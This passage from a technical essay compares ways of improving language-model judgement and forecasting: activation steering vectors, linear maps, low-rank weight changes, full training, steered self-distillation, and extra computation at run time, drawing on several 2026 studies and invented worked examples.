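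The results of Lee and colleagues show that a fair test needs both rare events and events with middling probabilities. In the city simulation, every model overestimated the probability of rare events. The models' average forecasts for these events ranged from 5% to 30%, while the true average was 1.5%, so a steering vector that lowered every forecast might seem to improve foresight. In the strategy game, the models that did best on rare events gave low probabilities in general, which made them less accurate on events with middling probabilities.

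Later layers can turn one vector into different changes for different questions, so a more robust check is whether steering improves the order of the forecasts, giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a standard division of the Brier score into parts. One part, reliability, measures whether events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Another, resolution, measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. A shift that keeps all the forecasts distinct and in the same order can improve reliability but not resolution.

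Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, give a clear example of steering that shifts answers in the same direction. They built a contrastive vector for the confidence a model states in words. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the steering strength from −0.75 to 0.75 raised average stated confidence from 18% to 86% on mathematics problems and from 18% to 88% on trivia. The steering made the model sound more confident whether or not it was likely to be right.

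Miao and Ungar set the steering strength separately for each question to match the model's confidence to its accuracy. They trained a linear probe to estimate from the model's activations how likely it was to answer correctly, and used the estimate to choose the strength. In Mistral-7B, this lowered the Brier score from 0.159 to 0.021. The model's answers did not improve, because the researchers steered only a separate run in which it stated its confidence. The activations already contained the information about accuracy, and the probe used it to adjust the steering for each question, which a fixed strength could not do.

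Steering can also improve the answers themselves. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) shifted activations along a learned direction for correctness. It reports higher accuracy and better calibration in all three models tested, so a low Brier score after steering doesn't always come from caution alone. The tests included multiple-choice questions from MMLU, where a model may represent the right answer without choosing it, so the gain could still come from eliciting knowledge the model already had.

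One can also test forecasts by changing one fact at a time, as with the flood barriers. A new fact should raise some forecasts and lower others. In the strategy game, Lee and colleagues revealed a fact about the future and asked the models for a second forecast. When the fact mattered noticeably, the models revised in the right direction 86–94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount, and on average their second forecasts were no better than their first. A wiser model should get both the direction and the size of the revision right.

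### Adding more steps

An improvement in inference should also persist as tasks require more steps. Suppose, in another invented example, that a model gets each step of a plan right 95% of the time and gives its final answer in a usable form 80% of the time. One vector raises the share of usable answers to 95%, and another raises accuracy at each step to 97%. If errors are independent, the success rates are as follows.

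| Steps required | Unsteered | Better answer format | Better steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 74% | 69% |
| 20 | 29% | 34% | 44% |
| 40 | 10% | 12% | 24% |

The format vector looks better on short plans, but at 40 steps its gain shrinks to 2 points, while the other vector more than doubles the success rate. An experimenter who tests only short plans could choose the wrong vector.

Forecasts can provide a similar test, because looking further ahead usually means following more consequences. In the strategy game, the models' average error on numerical questions more than doubled between turns 90 and 210, even after Lee and colleagues subtracted the unavoidable error due to chance. A vector that improves foresight should keep reducing the remaining error at longer horizons.

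Even if a steered model completes steps more reliably, the steering can still have elicited an ability the model already had. The test designer must also make each step depend on the result of the previous one. Otherwise, a model may handle several steps in parallel, and a plan that looks 20 steps long may require only a few in sequence.

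## Which interventions can add computation that a model lacks?

If a wisdom vector makes a model sound better without making it right more often, the experimenter needs a stronger intervention. One option is to make the change depend on the input, as training does. Another is to keep the weights fixed and have the model do more computation before it answers.

### From a fixed vector to full training

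The table lists interventions roughly in order of how finely the change each one makes can depend on the input. Here h is the residual stream at one position, and x is the input to a weight matrix W.

| Intervention | Formula | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | h + v | The same shift on every input |
| Conditional vector | h + g(h)v, where g(h) is 0 or 1 | Leaving some inputs alone |
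| Linear map | h + Ah | A different shift for each state |
| Small trained network | h + Pφ(Qh) | Shifts that depend on combinations of features |
| Low-rank weight change | (W + BC)x, where B and C are thin matrices | Changing how one part of the model reads the state |
| Full training | (W + ΔW)x for every matrix W | Many unrelated changes at once |

A conditional vector can solve the problem of the two flood barriers, which no constant push could. Suppose the vector pushes the model towards building, and is added only when a site will be in use for at least six years. The model then recommends a barrier at Site A and none at Site B. But the condition now determines the recommendation, so the computation comes from whoever wrote or trained the condition. The classifier that determined when to steer in the hybrid models of Venhoff and colleagues had a similar role.

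A linear map can reverse a bit, which a fixed vector cannot. If the state contains −1 or +1 along a direction u of length 1, the map

h − 2u(u·h)

turns each value into the other. However, a linear map cannot calculate whether two bits agree. If the bits a and b are each −1 or +1, their product is 1 when they agree and −1 when they differ. Reversing both bits leaves the product unchanged, but it reverses the output of any linear map. A small network with two neurons can do it, because ab = |a + b| − 1 and two neurons can calculate an absolute value.

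A shift in the residual stream affects every later part that reads it, whereas a weight change can alter how one part reads the stream without changing the others. It can therefore swap the two lookups in the earlier example of an attention head, which no fixed vector could do. The swap only has to lower both scores of 2 to 1 and raise both scores of 1 to 2. A rank-one weight change is enough, provided that the two queries differ from each other and the two keys do too.

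A weight change of rank r can use only r numbers calculated from its input and can write along only r directions. Full training has no such limit, which probably matters most when a model has to learn many unrelated things. But full training does not add layers, so each forward pass still has the same number of steps. Inserting a large trained network into the model does add layers, so the order in the table is only approximate.

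Steering with a matrix also amounts to changing the model's weights, even if the original weights stay frozen. Adding a fixed vector to the state only adds a constant to the output of a weight matrix W applied to that state. If the experimenter instead multiplies the state h by a matrix M, the output is W(Mh) = (WM)h, the same as replacing W with WM. Postmus and Abreu point out that one can therefore merge their steering matrix into the query, key and value weights that follow it.

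### A constant against a linear map

*Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) compares several of these interventions. It tests how well each can replace about 30 worked examples on eight classification tasks, such as naming the topic of a news article or deciding whether a film review is positive.

Llama-3.1-8B's final state was recorded for each of 256 training queries, with and without the examples in the prompt. The difference between the two states is the effect of the examples on that query. The best constant is the average difference. The linear map and the networks are fitted to predict each difference from the state without examples.

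| What replaces the worked examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.48% |
| Constant vector | 55.72% |
| Linear map | 75.21% |
| Two-layer network | 77.74% |
| 16-layer network | 79.36% |
| (Worked examples in the prompt) | 82.66% |

The constant did worse than no correction. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model's score for "positive" minus its score for "negative" is 1 for a good review and −1 for a bad one, so it labels both correctly. With worked examples, the differences become 6 and −2, so the examples added 5 and −1, an average of 2. Adding 2 to both original differences gives 3 and 1, which is closer to the target on average, but the model now labels the bad review positive. The best linear correction adds three times the original difference, which gives 4 and −4, and both labels are right.

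This comparison understates how well constant vectors can perform, because Kwon and colleagues added them at the final layer. A constant vector added there can only make some labels more likely and others less likely, as with the last-layer vectors trained on mathematics. Function vectors added at earlier layers reached 66.75% in the same model. The linear map still beat them by about 9 points, compared with 19 points for the final-layer vectors.

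The linear map helped much less with multi-step problems. On GSM8K, the model scored 22.33% without examples and 49.67% with them. The best version of the map, applied at every token, reached 28.56%. The map recovered about 61% of the benefit of examples in classification but only 23% in mathematics. A map at the last layer can change which token comes next, but it acts too late to change the calculation leading up to that token.

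A correction can also bring in ability from another model. Kwon and colleagues fitted a map that moved the predictions of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights towards those of a 72-billion-weight model that had seen worked examples. When the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, the smaller model scored 76.00% with worked examples in its own prompt and 90.24% with the larger model's map. The smaller model's internal state must have contained information that separates the two kinds of sentence, but the map added a modest amount of computation by supplying a better rule for turning that information into a label. The larger model was worse at sorting questions by the type of answer they need, and on that task its map lowered accuracy to 71.16%, compared with 84.32% for the smaller model's own map.

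### Turning a weight change into a vector

The same issue arises when someone tries to copy the effect of training with a vector. If training changes a matrix W to W + ΔW, its output on the state h becomes

(W + ΔW)h = Wh + ΔWh.

The shift to copy is ΔWh, which depends on the state h. The best fixed substitute is ΔWh̄, where h̄ is the average state, and it leaves an error of ΔW(h − h̄) on each input. If training adds 3 to some score on half the inputs and 1 on the other half, a fixed shift of 2 reproduces most of the effect. But if training adds 1 on half the inputs and subtracts 1 on the other half, the best fixed shift is 0, which reproduces none of the effect. This would happen if a model learned to favour barriers at sites like A and oppose them at sites like B.

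Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, apply this idea to whole networks. They first train a LoRA weight change for a behaviour and multiply it by a strength s. For small s, the state at a given layer is approximately

h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s·d(x),

where d(x) is the rate at which the state changes with s on the prompt x. They average d(x) over many prompts, and the result is an ordinary steering vector. The method has two sources of error. The straight-line approximation gets worse in proportion to s², and the average ignores how d(x) varies between prompts. Kunda and colleagues prove upper limits on both errors and design a way of combining weight changes that keeps the errors small.

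They tested three styles (bullet points, sophisticated language and elaborate analogies) in three models. The table shows how often answers had the requested style, alone or with others, when the weight changes were combined in a standard way.

| Style | Weight changes at all layers | Fixed vectors at one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet points | 94.3% | 63.5% |
| Sophisticated language | 66.1% | 44.2% |
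| Analogies | 74.2% | 20.2% |

Analogies lost the most when a fixed vector replaced changed weights, perhaps because an analogy has to fit the question, whereas bullet points look much the same on any topic. Part of the gap comes from using a single layer. With vectors at every layer, one of the three models produced analogies 69.8% of the time, close to the 82.8% it reached with changed weights. The other two models almost never produced analogies, even with vectors at every layer.

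Input-dependent shifts do not always work better than fixed ones. In the same experiment, the fixed vectors of Kunda and colleagues averaged 42.6% across the three styles, while the best existing method with input-dependent shifts averaged 30.3%. The fixed vectors came from weights already trained on the behaviour, which probably mattered more here than whether the shift depended on the input.

### Where the match holds and where it fails

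Adila and colleagues also used trained shifts. The target is the difference between the fully trained model's state and the original model's state at the end of each layer. An unrestricted shift could match this difference exactly, so the practical question is how simple the shift can be. They trained linear maps of rank 8 at the end of every layer and compared the results with full training on six tests of reasoning, mathematics and list operations. They report that, across four models, the maps came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full training on average, while fixed vectors in the same places fell short by 1.7 to 4.7 points.

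These differences are small, and on several tests the fixed vectors did as well as full training. The largest gap was on ListOps, which tests nested operations on lists of digits. Qwen3-4B scored 77.1% with full training, 74.0% with the linear maps and 65.3% with fixed vectors. The gap was much smaller in the other three models, so it is only weak evidence that nested operations are especially hard for fixed vectors.

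The theory behind the match applies only to small changes, because the terms it omits grow with the square of the change. The match can also fail when the shift is applied at the end of a layer. By that point, the MLP's output has been added to the stream that skipped the MLP, so a linear map can't treat the two separately.

For example, suppose a layer receives a number x and outputs x + ReLU(x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. It turns −1 into −1 and 2 into 4. Now suppose the task requires the absolute value, so the outputs should be 1 and 2. Multiplying the layer's output by a constant cannot work, since the first case needs −1 and the second needs ½. Changing only the weight on the ReLU term cannot work either, because that term is 0 when x is −1. Changing the weight to −2 and then multiplying the output by −1 gives

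−(x − 2ReLU(x)),

which is 1 for the first input and 2 for the second. The two changes together compute something that neither can compute alone.

Adila and colleagues trained weight changes and activation shifts together, and required them to write in perpendicular directions so that they would not learn the same thing. In one small model, the combination scored 24.4% on GSM8K, compared with 23.4% for full training and 21.6% for activation shifts alone. Elsewhere it often added little or nothing, so the extra flexibility may rarely matter in practice.

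### Training a model on its own steered predictions

A fixed vector can also help train a model and then be removed. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) used a steered copy of a model to train the original.

DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model trained to write long chains of thought, attempted 512 mathematics problems four times each. A vector was then built by contrasting the attempts that reached the right answer within 8,192 tokens with all the others, including correct ones that took longer. A frozen copy of the model with this vector added became the teacher.

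During training, the student generated a solution without steering. The teacher computed its own probabilities for each next token in that solution, and training adjusted the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The teacher never had access to a reference solution. After training, the student ran without the teacher or the vector.

The student's average score on four sets of contest problems rose from 67.6% to 71.9%. Adding the same vector to the original model while it wrote its own solutions cut the score to 25.6%. The vector did help over shorter stretches. When Lu and colleagues had the model continue part of an unsuccessful or overlong solution, it reached the right answer 66.0% of the time with the vector and 26.6% without it. Steering every token of a long solution may let small disturbances build up, whereas the student learned only from corrections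 to text written without steering. Training also limited how much any single vocabulary entry could contribute, although Lu and colleagues did not test whether this explains the difference.

The direction of the vector mattered. Using a random vector, shuffling the original's entries or reversing it made the student get worse as training went on. The student also learned different things at different points in a solution, even though the vector was fixed. In passages expressing uncertainty, the teacher made "probably" and "perhaps" less likely and "wait" more likely. In final answers, it made "Therefore" and "Thus" more likely. The frozen layers produced this variation, and training then stored its effects in the student's weights.

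It is less clear whether the student gained a new ability or consolidated an old one. Much of the evidence points to consolidation:

- The original models already solved most of the problems used to build the vectors. In each of the five models tested, more than 90% of these problems had at least two correct solutions among four attempts.
- A vector that contrasted only short correct solutions with long correct ones also improved the student, so part of the lesson was to reach an answer sooner.
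- A vector built from easy problems worked almost as well for training on hard problems as one built from hard problems (70.6% against 71.0%).

The programming results are harder to explain this way. With one attempt per problem, the student solved 51.0% and the original model 49.6%. With twelve attempts, the student solved 70.9% and the original 65.7%. If training had only made the model's existing solutions more frequent, the gap should have narrowed with more attempts, but it widened. But the difference at twelve attempts is only nine problems out of 175, and the original model might solve the same problems with more attempts.

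Even if the student did gain a new ability, this would not show that a fixed vector can supply missing computation. The vector shaped what the student learned, but the weights changed by training would perform any new computation.

### More work at run time

A model can also get more computation without changing its weights. Written reasoning gives it extra forward passes that build on earlier results. Sampling several answers repeats the whole attempt. In search, a program or the model itself explores several partial solutions and continues only the promising ones. Tools such as a calculator or a database do work outside the model and return the result as text.

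| Source of extra work | What a fixed vector can do |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Make the model write more steps |
| Several samples | Change how varied the answers are, but not draw more of them |
| Search | Prompt the model to backtrack within one answer, if its weights support this |
| Tools | Make the model request a tool more often, if it knows how and has access |

Tools can supply computation that the weights lack. A model that cannot work out 1 − 0.98¹⁰ can send the expression to a calculator and get 18.3%. A vector that made the model use the calculator more often would lead to a correct figure for each site, although the vector contains no arithmetic. The model would still have to recognise that it needs this calculation and enter the right numbers, and the vector would not help without a program to run the request.

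Sampling several answers can help more than a round of training. In Lu and colleagues' programming experiment, drawing twelve answers instead of one raised the original model's score from 49.6% to 65.7%, while training raised its single-attempt score by 1.4 points. The gain from sampling depends on someone being able to pick out the correct program, which test cases often make possible.

Nobody can run test cases on advice about a friendship or a career. A majority vote among the samples is an alternative, but it improves accuracy only where the model is already right more often than wrong. If each answer to a yes-or-no question has an independent 60% chance of being right, a majority of eleven is right 75% of the time, but this falls to 25% if each answer has a 40% chance. Samples from one model tend to share the same mistakes, so voting usually helps less than this calculation suggests.

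### Choosing an intervention for better judgement

Anyone trying to improve a model's judgement should first find out where its decisions go wrong, because different failures need different remedies. If the model is mainly not inclined to weigh decisions, an instruction or a steering vector may be enough, and the instruction is easier to try. If it loses track of a long calculation, it needs room to write out the steps, or a calculator. If it doesn't know how long a site will be in use, it has to look this up or ask the user.

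Training is the more promising remedy if the model has the facts and enough time but still gives the wrong considerations too much weight. The right weight usually varies from case to case, so the correction has to vary too. A conditional vector or a linear map may be enough if the model already represents what distinguishes the cases, but otherwise the model's parameters have to change.

Steering could be used in that training through self-distillation. The experimenter would build the vector from decisions that turned out to be correct and incorrect, not from answers that sound wise and unwise. In mathematics, Lu and colleagues raised the student's score to 70.8% with a vector built from only 64 labelled attempts at 16 problems.

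Labels for judgement are less reliable, because a sensible decision can turn out badly. An event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five, so a vector built from a few such cases could mostly reflect luck. Using decisions whose best choice can be calculated, or simulated worlds with known probabilities, avoids this problem.

The experimenter should also check what the student has learned to leave out. Using "probably" and "perhaps" less often may help a model finish a contest problem, but it could also make the model's forecasts overconfident. The trained model therefore needs testing on new decisions with known answers, just as a steered one does.
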